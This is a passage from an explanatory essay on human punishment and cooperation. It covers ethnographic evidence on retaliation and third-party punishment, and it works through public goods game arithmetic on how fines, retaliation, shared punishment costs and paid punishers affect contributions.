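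These figures are evidence against the claim that retaliation is more universal, but they don't show which came first. Ethnographers may be more likely to write about a trial or a public shaming than about a private quarrel. Garfield and colleagues also count punishment by institutions and any action that leaves the offender worse off, even if the punisher gives up little. A chief fining a thief would therefore count, although this differs from a bystander sacrificing something to punish a stranger.

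Some of their results fit the earlier argument. In societies with more specialised work and more political organisation, retaliation was less common and punishment on behalf of the wider community was more common. Punishment on behalf of relatives was more common where kinship mattered more in social life. Third parties may therefore have punished in early societies too, but mainly to defend their families.

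### When harm supports cooperation

Fines encourage cooperation less when they also fall on contributors. If each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to the contributor, a player who keeps 20 tokens earns 12 more than he would by contributing them. Fines make contributing worthwhile only if free-riders lose over 12 tokens more to fines than contributors do. If free-riders lose 15 and contributors lose nothing, contributing earns more. If contributors lose 6 as well, the difference falls to 9 and free-riding earns more, even though the group is punishing more. In Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, low contributors responded less to fines in cities where students also fined high contributors.

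Concern for relative payoff can help players identify whom to punish when they cannot see what others contributed. In a public goods game, the free-rider earns the most, so a player who fines the highest earner will punish the free-rider. Raihani and Bshary cite models in which punishment based on payoffs works at least as well as punishment based on behaviour. The same rule would also penalise a contributor who was rich for some other reason.

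Members also need to agree on what counts as a fair contribution. If one person expects 10 tokens and another expects 20, someone who gives 15 looks generous to the first and mean to the second. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, most groups that stayed together settled on contributing everything. In groups whose members changed, no amount became standard, and the most common contribution in the last round made up only 14 per cent of choices.

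Agreement also lets people share the cost of punishment. Taking 12 from a free-rider costs a lone punisher 4, but three people acting together pay only 1.33 each. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* points out that people avoid most of the disadvantage of punishing if they punish only when others are also willing to.

Retaliation can make punishment too expensive to use. If the free-rider responds to a fine by paying 1 token to take 3 from the punisher, the punisher loses 4 tokens instead of 1. The free-rider must then contribute 10 extra tokens, instead of 2.5, before the punisher breaks even. Herrmann and colleagues see this danger as a reason for states to discourage revenge and take over punishment. They also suggest that private disapproval is more effective where courts work well, because people there are less inclined to retaliate.

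Raihani and Bshary likewise favour institutions that prevent punishers from acting out of rivalry. But an institution can give punishers other motives that undermine cooperation. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when third parties were paid to punish, the people they punished contributed less to others. A fine is a less convincing sign of wrongdoing when the punisher profits from it. The groups did not anticipate this effect and offered rewards for severe punishment, which reduced both cooperation and their own earnings.
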